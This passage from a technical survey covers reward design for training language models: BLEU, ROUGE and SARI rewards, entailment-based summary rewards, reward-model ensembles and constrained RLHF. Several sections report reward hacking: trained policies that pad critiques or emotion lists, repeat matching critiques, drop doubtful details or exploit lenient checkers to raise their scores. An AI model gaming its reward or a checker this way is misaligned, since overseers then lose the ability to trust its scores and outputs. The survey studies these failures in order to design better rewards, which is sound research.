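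Results from different sets of training requests support this explanation. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 requests with the lowest initial BLEU scores, the average rose from 34.3 to 45.3. It rose to 40.7 with 1,000 randomly chosen requests and fell to 33.4 with the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. BLEU was therefore useful only where the model's first answers were far from the reference. In the harder cases for faithfulness, the answer is already close to the reference, as when a summary has one wrong name.

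Gehrmann mentions a hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model responds and adds little new knowledge. If that holds for training of this length, BLEU only had to encourage complete, relevant answers that drew on what the model already knew, and didn't have to teach it correct dates.

References also need to be accurate, so that the reward favours correct facts along with the words that express them, and they need to be a suitable length. With references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training on the 1,000 hardest requests gave an average of 42.4. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave 34.6, hardly better than no training. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens (words or parts of words), while the policy could write at most 512. Against a typical Gemini reference, even a perfect 512-token answer would have a brevity penalty of about 0.73, and the reward would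 keep favouring answers longer than the policy could write.

Having several references seems less important. BLEU agreed with people slightly more often when it used five references, but the main training runs used only one. In the smaller experiment, training with five references gave an average of 44.2, compared with 45.3 for training with only the original reference.

The training was also short. Each request came up only once, so the policy had little chance to find weaknesses in the reward, and the model trained on the 1,000 hardest requests did no worse than the one trained on 5,000. We can't tell from these experiments what ten or a hundred times as much training on BLEU would do. After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-3B began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. The reward can't explain this directly, and Chang and colleagues think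 that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in the model.

Mathematics is a clear exception to BLEU's agreement with people. On a larger set of about 18,000 comparisons, BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent answers can look different, such as "one half" and "0.5", which share no words. A proof with one wrong sign also shares nearly all of its words with a correct one.

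### Matching rewards that models exploited

A measure that agrees with people's judgements of existing answers may still fail as a reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They were training models to compare two answers, critique them and choose the better one. Because a model can choose correctly for bad reasons, they added a reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. Like a word-overlap score, this rewarded matches with a human-written reference, but a language model judged the resemblance by meaning.

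Recall, the share of the human critiques that the model's critiques covered, was the most accurate measure on 49 examples the researchers checked by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it correctly identified good and bad critiques in 94% of cases. But when recall became the reward, the policy learned to write far too many critiques because, as in the basketball example, recall doesn't penalize extra guesses. Performance on benchmarks fell even as the reward rose.

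Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also takes account of precision. In long training runs, the policy then learned to repeat the same critique. Suppose a model writes three critiques and one matches a human critique, giving a precision of 1/3. If every repeat counts as another match, eight more copies of the matching critique raise precision to 9/11. BLEU's clipping prevents a model from gaining in this way by repeating words. Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by telling the judge to check for repetition first. The problem appeared only in the later stages of training, so the BLEU runs may have been too short to show problems of this kind.

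*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a model trained to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward compared the model's list of emotions with a human list and treated synonyms as the same emotion. Adding synonyms was therefore not penalised, while adding other emotions gave more chances of a match, and the model began to produce long lists.

Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by one of three penalties for listing more emotions than the human list. With *n* emotions in the model's list and *m* in the human one, the penalties for *n* > *m* are

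$$P_1=\frac{1}{n-m+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{m}{n},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

If the human list has three emotions and the model's has six, the three penalties multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. All three stopped the overlong lists. The test score was 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked the version with overlong lists.

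Researchers still use overlap scores as rewards in 2026, often with extra terms that block known ways of inflating the score. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) used SARI because Catalan had no suitable metric that works without references. SARI compares the words a simplified sentence keeps, adds and deletes with those in a reference. The researchers' starting model often failed to stop writing, and its overlong outputs frequently scored higher than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text matched more of the reference's words.

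Their reward contains two corrections:

$$R=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{SARI}}{100}-P_{\text{copy}}\right)\times P_{\text{len}}$$

The copy penalty is 0.5 if the output is identical to the original sentence and the reference is not. The length factor is 1 until the output is more than five words longer than the reference, and then falls exponentially. For a 20-word reference, a 30-word output keeps e⁻², or 14%, of its reward. During training, the share of outputs with a length penalty fell from almost 50% to 0–5%.

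The corrections prevent only the specific behaviour they target. A model can avoid the copy penalty by changing one word of the original sentence, and neither term detects a change in meaning. On a set of expert simplifications, SARI rose from 43.31 to 44.50 after training on English data. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues acknowledge that SARI does not correlate well with human judgment, so this gain alone doesn't show that the sentences became better or stayed accurate.

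Another option is to use overlap only to supplement other rewards. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (*LambdaPO*, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for the correct final answer, the right format and ROUGE-L overlap with a reference solution. The overlap term gives some credit to a solution that goes wrong only at the end, and they report that it improved results on a competition benchmark. A solution that resembles the reference but has the wrong answer does not get the correctness reward, so the policy has less to gain from resemblance alone.

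### How much the reward mattered in early experiments

The random-reward control in the BLEU experiment addresses an older dispute about why training on BLEU improved translation systems. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the gains may have had little to do with BLEU. They suspected that reinforcement learning mostly made the model's most probable words even more probable, which they called the peakiness effect.

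This can happen even if every output gets the same reward. Suppose a policy gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the reward is always 1, and training subtracts no baseline. The policy draws the likelier word 90% of the time, and each of those updates raises that word's internal score in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The other 10% of the time, it draws the other word, and the update lowers the likelier word's score in proportion to 0.9. The average change is zero, but nine updates in ten raise the likelier word's score. The same context rarely occurs more than a few times in translation training, so the updates that lower the score may never happen.

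Choshen and colleagues also simulated how long a useful reward takes to promote the right word. They used a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word parts, and gave a reward of 2 for the right word, 1 for each of the ten words that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. After 100,000 steps, the right word had become the most likely only when it had started in second place. In their real translation system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word was outside the top three about half the time. Training on BLEU raised that system's BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73. They concluded that such training helps mainly where the starting model is already nearly right.

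Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on German-to-English translation. One model had already learned from the kind of text used in the test, and another from a different kind. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
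| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus an average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Imitation of references | not tested | 29.38 |

All gains were small on familiar text, which may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little effect from the reward. On unfamiliar text, the BLEU reward added up to 6.7 points. A constant reward added nothing, even though it made the model's word choices more peaked than the plain BLEU reward did, so peakiness alone can't explain the gains. Subtracting a baseline or comparing several samples, both of which GRPO does, also helped considerably, because the update can then make a bad translation less likely. Imitating the references worked better still, as it did in the later experiment on instruction following.

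*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded outputs for resembling the model's other outputs, according to a learned similarity measure, and used a random reward as a control. In translation, the similarity reward raised the average score on COMET, a learned quality metric, from 0.616 to 0.719, and the random reward raised it to 0.638, so about a fifth of the gain could have come from the training procedure rather than the reward. In summarization with a Llama model, the random reward lowered ROUGE from 0.362 to 0.329. Training can evidently raise or lower a model's scores even if the reward contains no information.

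This affects which early failures researchers can blame on overlap rewards. The evidence is strongest where they changed the reward but kept the training method much the same, as Pasunuru and Bansal did when they compared CIDEr with and without an entailment penalty. Selecting summaries by ROUGE also provides good evidence, because it involved no training and quality still fell when N was large.

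Comparisons of one model before and after training are weaker evidence. Captioning models named more absent objects after training on CIDEr, but a model that puts more probability on its likeliest words might also write "table" after "sitting" more often, whatever the reward was. To separate this effect from that of CIDEr, researchers would need to train the same model on random rewards and count the absent objects again. A constant reward would not work as a control with the self-critical method, because subtracting the baseline would reduce every reward to zero.

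The starting models were probably part of the problem too. In 2017, human raters judged video captions from a model trained on BLEU worse than those from its baseline. In 2025, training on BLEU brought a modern language model close to one trained on human preferences. The tasks, references and training methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a better starting model. But it fits the conclusion of Choshen and colleagues that the reward can do little unless good outputs are already among the model's most likely outputs.

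## Summarization with an entailment reward

An entailment checker works on text, so it can process a news article but not the video in the captioning task. A reward for summaries can therefore use either the reference summary or the article as the premise. Researchers have tried both, with very different results.

### Checking each sentence against the reference

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail with the reference as the premise. For each sentence of the output, a checker estimates the probability that the reference entails it. The reward is the average of these probabilities multiplied by a length factor. For an output *y* of *n* words in *k* sentences, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, and a reference *y\** of *m* words,

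$$\text{Entail}(y)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(y^*\text{ entails }s_i)\right)\times\frac{n}{m}$$

They chose the reference as the premise partly because it is much shorter than the article. They also assumed that the article entails the reference, and therefore entails everything the reference entails. The full article worked less well as the premise, most likely because the checker had not been trained on such long premises.

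The length factor offsets the misleadingly high entailment scores that very short sentences can get. Suppose the reference has 50 words. The six-word summary "the company cut jobs last year" might have an entailment probability of 0.95, while a 48-word summary that covers most of the story averages 0.6. The short summary would have the higher reward without the factor, which reduces its reward to 0.95 × 6/50 = 0.11, compared with 0.6 × 48/50 = 0.58 for the long one.

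But the factor also removes the penalty for unsupported sentences. If every sentence has about ℓ words, then *n* = *k*ℓ, the *k* cancels, and the reward becomes a sum:

$$\text{Entail}(y)=\frac{\ell}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(y^*\text{ entails }s_i)$$

An extra sentence can then only raise the reward. With a 60-word reference, two 20-word sentences with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 get a reward of 0.57. Adding a third 20-word sentence with a probability of 0.05, which the reference almost certainly doesn't entail, raises the reward to 0.58. A well-supported third sentence would raise it to 0.87, so the reward still favours entailed sentences, but it doesn't penalize adding unsupported ones. Capping the length factor at 1 would restore that penalty only for outputs longer than the reference.

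As in captioning, Pasunuru and Bansal combined the entailment check with an overlap score. They alternated between ROUGE-L and entailment as the reward, switching after each small batch of articles and using the self-critical update throughout. This avoids the need for a weight like the λ in the captioning penalty, and no single update balances overlap against entailment. A summary with high overlap and one wrong name can become more probable in a ROUGE batch and less probable in an entailment batch.

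The table shows the main results. METEOR, another overlap score, weights recall more heavily than precision. The entailment score is the average probability that the reference entails a sentence of the output.

| Training | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 36.07 | 18.27 | 27.21% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 36.66 | 18.93 | 28.23% |
| Entailment reward | 36.44 | 20.15 | 28.98% |
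| Both rewards, alternating | 37.13 | 19.94 | not reported |

Training on ROUGE alone produced more than half of the rise in the entailment score. The entailment reward added only another 0.75 points, even though the same checker supplied both the reward and the score. That checker was right on 74.5% of ordinary test pairs. The reinforcement learning stage used only 5,000 articles, less than 2% of the training data, which may have kept the changes small. The model trained on entailment had the highest METEOR score but a lower ROUGE-L score than the one trained on ROUGE. Longer summaries could produce that pattern, and the length factor would encourage them, but the paper doesn't report lengths.

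In 100 comparisons, people preferred summaries from a model rewarded for both entailment and a weighted form of ROUGE over summaries from an earlier model trained by imitation. On relevance, the reward-trained model won 55 to 34. The raters were told to count contradictory or unrelated information against a summary, but also to consider importance and repetition. Nobody compared the summaries with those of the model trained on ROUGE alone, so the result doesn't show what the entailment reward contributed.

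### References that the article does not support

The assumption that the article entails the reference is fairly safe for CNN/Daily Mail, where the references mostly reuse sentences from the article. It fails for XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, because each reference is an article's opening sentence and the source is the rest of the text. A journalist can put a name or date in the opening sentence and never repeat it, so the source may not entail the reference.

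Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the references for 500 of these articles. They counted a reference as unsupported only if all three had marked at least one of the same words. Even by this rule, 76.9% of the references contained something that the article did not support, which leaves 23.1% that did not count as unsupported. In a later study of 100 articles, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, reported a close figure, with 23.6% of ratings judging the reference to be supported.

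Four models trained to imitate such references included unsupported content about as often, in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries. The journalists presumably knew that their additions were true, but Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of what the models added from outside the article was wrong. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary called him Nigel Goldsmith and described him as the leader of a different party and the winner of the election itself. That summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, well above the best model's average of 38.4 over all 500 articles.

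The reference for that article also gave the year of the election, 2016, which the article did not mention. Suppose a simplified reference reads "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election", and a perfect checker gives a probability of 1 to entailed sentences and 0 to all others:

| Output | Does the article support it? | ROUGE-L (β = 1) | Entailment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zac Goldsmith will contest the London mayoral election | Yes | 0.94 | 0.89 |
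| Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Zac Goldsmith won 70% of the votes | Yes | 0.38 | 0 |

Both rewards are highest for the one output that the article does not support. They are also low for the third output, which reports a fact that is in the article but not in the reference.

The article doesn't give the year, so any year the policy adds is a guess. A summary with the wrong year would score 0.89 on ROUGE-L and 0 on entailment. By the formula for guessing, adding a year raises the expected ROUGE-L score if the year has more than a 47% chance of being right. Under the entailment reward, the threshold is 89%. Checking entailment against the reference therefore discourages guessing much more than overlap does, but it still rewards a guess that is very likely to be right. In this example, that reward comes from the length factor, since the reference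 entails the summary equally well with the correct year or with no year.

Some unsupported details are true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that about 30% of the entities (names, dates and similar items) in a leading model's summaries did not come from the article, and that more than half of these were correct. This is compatible with the 90% error rate, which comes from judgments of whole summaries. A summary that adds one true name and one false one counts as wrong, even though half of its additions are correct. The two figures probably also come from different models. Whether a true addition is welcome depends on the purpose of the summary. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make the summary better, but they would mislead someone who wants to know what the article reported.

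### Checking the summary against the article

Maynez and colleagues also tried an entailment checker with the article as the premise. Its scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with 0.16 for ROUGE-L. When they used it to choose among the four models' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, up from 26.9% for the best single model. They warned that such a score is easy to game, since an article always entails its own first sentence.

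Roit and colleagues turned this kind of check into a reward. Their policy was T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, which they had first trained to imitate the XSum references. For a summary *y* of an article *x*, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log P(x\text{ entails }y)+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{policy}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Neither term involves a reference, so this stage of training can use articles that have no summary.

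The logarithm heavily penalizes summaries with a very low entailment probability. A probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 before weighting, 0.5 contributes −0.7, and 0.01 contributes −4.6. The weight α determines how far the policy can move from the starting model to improve entailment. If a new summary has a probability of 0.9 where the old one had 0.1, the gain is (1 − α) log 9. This offsets the KL penalty until the new summary is 9^((1−α)/α) times as likely as it was under the starting model, which is about 6,600 times for α = 0.2 and about 390 million times for α = 0.1.

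The researchers trained a version with each setting. The one with α = 0.1 also sampled its summaries more randomly during training. Three people rated each summary for 100 test articles, answering yes or no to four questions. Support means the article backs everything in the summary, and salience means the summary covers the important information. Raters had to answer no for even a slight fault.

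| Version | Passes the checker | Support | Salience | Conciseness | ROUGE-L | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 37.56 | 21.7 |
| Imitation, failing references removed | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 36.24 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 37.29 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 34.75 | 17.7 |

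The fourth question was whether the summary was comprehensible. Raters judged the imitation model's summaries comprehensible in 99.0% of ratings, but supported by the article in only 27.3%. After training with α = 0.1, comprehensibility was still 98.7%, while support had doubled, a gain of 29 points. The published margins of error, about five points, were calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. The true margins are probably wider, but the gain in support is too large to be chance.

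ROUGE-L fell by almost three points in the version that people rated best on support, salience and conciseness. The drop makes more sense given that people rated the references at only 23.6% for support, 62.6% for salience and 30.3% for conciseness. Leaving out the journalist's unsupported additions improves a summary but reduces its word overlap with the reference.

Removing references that failed the checker and training by imitation on the rest helped much less, partly because the checker was lenient. It accepted about 60% of the training references, although people judged fewer than a quarter of the test references to be supported by their sources.

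The same leniency explains most of the gap between the 94.7% of summaries that passed the checker and the 56.6% that people considered supported. At least 38 in every 100 summaries passed the checker but were not considered supported by the raters. The gap was already 37 points before reward training, so it does not show that the policy mainly learned to exploit the checker's errors. If every summary that the raters considered supported also passed the checker, the supported share of passing summaries rose from 43% to 60% with reward training. A separate automatic measure, based on using the article to answer questions about the summary, also improved, from 41.1 to 54.8.

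A reward based on overall human preferences doesn't necessarily make summaries more faithful to their source. Roit and colleagues ran their entailment checker on summaries of Reddit posts by the 6.7-billion-parameter policy that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on such preferences. The checker judged 94.6% of them to be supported by the posts, compared with 94.1% for T5-XXL trained only by imitation and 99.4% for T5-XXL trained with the entailment reward. The comparison is only suggestive, because the same checker supplied both the reward and the scores, and the policies started from different models.

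### Fewer details, fewer errors

An entailment reward with the article as the premise gives a summary no credit for including more information. If each detail has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a summary with five details is fully supported 59% of the time, and one with two details 81% of the time. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from leaving out every doubtful detail.

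Roit and colleagues looked at how summaries changed during training with α = 0.2. They saved the policy every 4,000 steps, had each saved version summarize the same 200 articles, and picked 60 cases in which the checker's verdict had changed from one version to the next. Most had gone from failing to passing. The main changes were as follows, with some cases counted twice:

| Change | Cases out of 60 |
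|---|---|
| Dropped a detail, such as a time, place or cause | 27 |
| Changed the main claim | 16 |
| Replaced a specific detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced one person or thing with another | 8 |

In one summary, "landed in Florida" was changed to "returned to Earth" in a description of two astronauts. Another summary originally described two people under arrest on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death. The new version omitted the suspected crime, but it also changed the boy's age from three to four, so the omission may not be the only reason it now passed. Other changes made summaries worse. The new version of a summary about a football manager who had sworn at fans on live television replaced the name of the player involved, and it failed.

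With α = 0.1, the summaries were 18% shorter than those of the imitation model. Raters evidently didn't mind most of the omissions, since salience rose along with support. XSum summaries are one sentence long, and leaving out a doubtful detail can easily improve one, but leaving out the manslaughter charge is harder to defend.

The KL penalty did not always prevent much larger cuts in length. Roit and colleagues trained models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, using the same settings. The two larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the smallest cut its summaries to about half the length of the references. The researchers suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty, which compares the policy with its starting model, is higher for those summaries.

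The length factor in Pasunuru and Bansal's reward would have countered this failure, because it halves the reward for a summary half as long as the reference. The factor uses only the reference's length, so it works even if the article does not support what the reference says. A reward could therefore combine a capped length factor with a check against the article, although neither group tested this.

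### Errors that the checker accepts

People rated 100 summaries from the version with α = 0.1, and a majority of raters found 39 of them unsupported. Only five of these contradicted the article, and another five contained major inventions. The fault in 28 others was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. The checker had accepted most of them.

For example, an article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. O'Malley had been an ambassador to Ireland, which the policy must have learned from other text. Roit and colleagues suspect that the checker makes such mistakes because it also relies on what it learned in training, not only on the article. The policy and checker were both T5-XXL models, so they had probably learned many of the same facts and errors. A reward from this checker therefore partly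 measures whether a claim sounds true rather than whether the article supports it.

Entailment checkers also often mistake shared words for evidence of entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "the doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "the doctor paid the actor". They tested four checkers that did well on ordinary sentence pairs, and all four were almost always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When it did not, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, far below the 50% expected from chance.

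The training data helps to explain this. All four models had learned from MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. When the premise in a pair contains every word of the hypothesis, it entails the hypothesis in 2,158 cases and fails to in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a special rule for these negations and still treat overlap as entailment everywhere else.

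One of the four checkers, Decomposable Attention, has the design that Pasunuru and Bansal used for their summary reward. It matches the words of two sentences without using their order. With the reference "police killed the gunman", it must therefore give the same entailment probability to "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police". ROUGE-L gives the reversed sentence half the score of the correct one, so the entailment reward was worse at detecting swapped roles than the overlap score it was meant to correct. Matching words without their order may also explain why training on ROUGE alone raised the entailment score, since a checker that responds to shared words will tend to give higher scores to summaries with more of them.

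Better training data can reduce the problem. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in their test, equal to about 8% of the original training set, three of the checkers did very well on new examples of the same kinds. Decomposable Attention still failed wherever the answer depended on word order. The improvement didn't always carry over to kinds of sentence that weren't added. When the extra training contained only misleading passives, BERT, the most advanced of the four, got all the true passive examples wrong, so it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

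This fault seems less important in the reward that Roit and colleagues used. Their checker was much larger and was trained on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier checkers. If it had often accepted rearranged words as supported, one would expect many swapped roles among the 39 unsupported summaries, but only five contradicted the article. The share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%. Leaving out invented names would raise this share, but so would exploiting a preference for overlap, so the figure doesn't show whether the policy exploited one. The copied runs of words stayed very short, so the policy was not copying whole passages from the article.

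### How accurate checkers are now

In 2025, Gehrmann compared several ways of judging whether an article supports a summary, using 7,793 summaries from SEAHORSE, a collection of human ratings in several languages. The large language models in the comparison received the same instructions as the human raters.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 |
| General entailment checker | 0.43 |
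| Large language models | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Dedicated model trained on SEAHORSE ratings | 0.59 |

The dedicated model had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection. The best language model matched the raters' judgments 73.9% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (73%). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other in 89% of cases, so they were probably responding to similar features of the text, though these may not have been the features that mattered to people. Other studies had found language models better than dedicated ones, and Gehrmann concluded that it was still unclear which were better for summaries.

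*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested methods of scoring factuality by adding more and more factual errors to answers and measuring how closely the scores tracked the errors. Language models asked to judge factuality directly were less reliable than methods with more explicit steps. The paper recommends a method in which a freely available language model splits an answer into sentences and an entailment model classifies each one.

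LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the largest public comparison of checkers, ranks them on 11 collections of claims that people have compared with a document. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. The maintainers report that one dedicated checker with 7 billion parameters outperformed much bigger models, which they attribute to its carefully selected training data.

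*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports checkers' scores as of 15 November 2026. The best published checker, a specialized model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 79.5%, as did Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models. Specialized models no longer have a clear lead over general ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims, a general-purpose frontier model scored 79.6%, while two specialized commercial models scored 78.7% and 77.8%.

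Results are much weaker than these averages on multi-sentence news summaries with a single wrong detail. In the CNN/Daily Mail part of the benchmark, 57 of the 558 summaries are unsupported. The two specialized models accepted 97% and 98% of the supported summaries but caught only 21 and 19 of the unsupported ones. The combined product caught 33, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time. The errors that it caught and the better specialized model missed were mostly small, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time or quantity. Hobbs and Hinson sell the product, and 57 cases is a small sample. But the six leading published checkers also do badly on these summaries, with balanced accuracies between 63.9% and 67.8%.

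On the benchmark's XSum summaries, the better specialized model caught 75% of the unsupported ones and wrongly rejected 24% of the supported ones. Discarding every summary it rejects would reduce the share of unsupported summaries from 49% to 24% on XSum, but only from 10% to 7% on CNN/Daily Mail. None of these summaries had been optimized against the checker. In training, the policy gets no signal to remove errors that the checker accepts, and most of the errors left in the summaries by Roit and colleagues' best policy were of that kind.

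## Conservative rewards: ensembles, limits and all-or-nothing scoring

Conservative rewards are designed on the assumption that any score or checker makes mistakes, so they give less credit where the reward is least trustworthy. A simple example is Pasunuru and Bansal's captioning penalty, which lowers the credit for overlap when a separate check casts doubt on the caption. Later designs use other warning signs, such as disagreement among several reward models, a suspiciously high score, a large departure from the starting model, or any detected error in the output.

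### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble combines the scores that several reward models give each output. A cautious combination, such as the minimum, gives a high reward only to outputs that every model rates highly, so it can screen out those that only some models overrate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and summarizing XSum articles faithfully.

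Taking the minimum score across an ensemble makes sense only if the models' scores share a scale. A model trained on human preferences learns which of two outputs is better, so it could add 5 to all its scores for one post without changing any preference. Its score would then almost never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. The entailment checkers for XSum did not need this, because they output probabilities.

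The reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but differences appeared when they were used to select outputs. One of the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, gave an average score of 2.88 to the Reddit summaries it selected from sets of 64. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Models that share pretraining therefore share some of their overestimates.

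The next table shows how often a separate reward model with 11 billion parameters rated the selected Reddit summary above one from the starting model. Each ensemble had five members. Selecting with a single reward model gave 85.3%.

| Combination | Members differ only in fine-tuning | Members differ in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
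| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Differences in pretraining helped more than combining the scores cautiously. Taking the minimum score did worse than taking the mean in both columns, although it did slightly better with the smallest reward models.

Reinforcement learning optimises the reward more strongly than selection does. In the Reddit experiment, a weaker KL penalty let the policy raise its reward further. The next table gives the average score from the 11-billion-parameter model when the ensemble's rewards are combined by taking their mean.

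| Size of reward models | Reward | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Ensemble, same pretraining | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Ensemble, different pretraining | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 220 million | Single model | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Ensemble, same pretraining | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Ensemble, different pretraining | −0.34 | −0.82 |

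With the medium-sized reward models, only the ensemble whose members had different pretraining withstood the extra optimization, and with the smallest ones, none did. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. A general language model that had not seen that data found more cases where further training made the outputs worse.

These results are less encouraging than those of Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. That study trained its smaller models on the preferences of a large reward model instead of human judges. Real preference data may be harder for an ensemble, because every member can learn the same mistake from people's habits.

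### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles helped least on XSum, where the reward came from entailment checkers that took the article as the premise. The ensembles scored only slightly better than a single checker, and it made little difference whether their members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained a smaller share of numbers, both with each of the five checkers alone and with all five together.

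A line of algebra explains why combining them did not help. Write member *i*'s score as the output's true quality *q*, plus an error *e* that all members share, plus an error *d*ᵢ of its own:

$$r_i = q + e + d_i, \qquad \min_i r_i = q + e + \min_i d_i$$

If all the checkers share the same error *e*, the minimum of their scores still contains all of it, as do the mean and the median. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't remove it either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the standard deviation unchanged. For example, if an output deserves 0.3 and one checker gives it 0.9 while the other four give it 0.3, the minimum is 0.3. If all five give it 0.9, the minimum is 0.9.

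More members can't solve this. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the mean of *k* members has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 samples, error had three times the variance of support, so a quarter of a high score came from support. Averaging five ensemble members whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would raise that share to 48%. If the correlation were 0.8, five members would raise it to only 28%, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 29%.

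On XSum, all five checkers can overrate a summary even when they judge entailment correctly. If a summary leaves out the number of people injured, the article still supports the rest, so all five correctly accept it. The reward is too high because none of the checkers gives credit for information. Since their scores don't disagree, the ensemble can't detect the error.

It is unclear whether the shorter summaries were worse, because Eisenstein and colleagues measured them with another entailment checker and had no people rate them. In the study by Roit and colleagues, people preferred the summaries written by a policy that had learned to leave out doubtful details.

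The shared errors were clearer in the other tasks. The assistant learned to write about half its answers as lists, compared with only about 8% in the preference data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. Ensembles often capture uncertainty in borderline cases but underestimate it for text unlike their training data, and reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce such text.

Combining overlap scores has the same weakness. In the basketball example, the false caption with "football" outscored the true one with "a sport" on both BLEU and ROUGE-L. Taking the lower of the two scores for each caption still favours the false one, because both measures count the same matching words.

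### Holding the score at a limit

Selecting by overlap helps at first and does harm later, so another option is to stop raising the score at the turning point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward was METEOR, which measured overlap with the original next line. The other, the intent score, was 1 if a classifier put the generated and original lines in the same category, such as a question, and 0 if not.

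They found the stopping point as follows:

1. They trained some policies on METEOR alone and others on intent alone, without a KL penalty.
2. During training, they repeatedly measured the outputs with a separate evaluation score. It rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.
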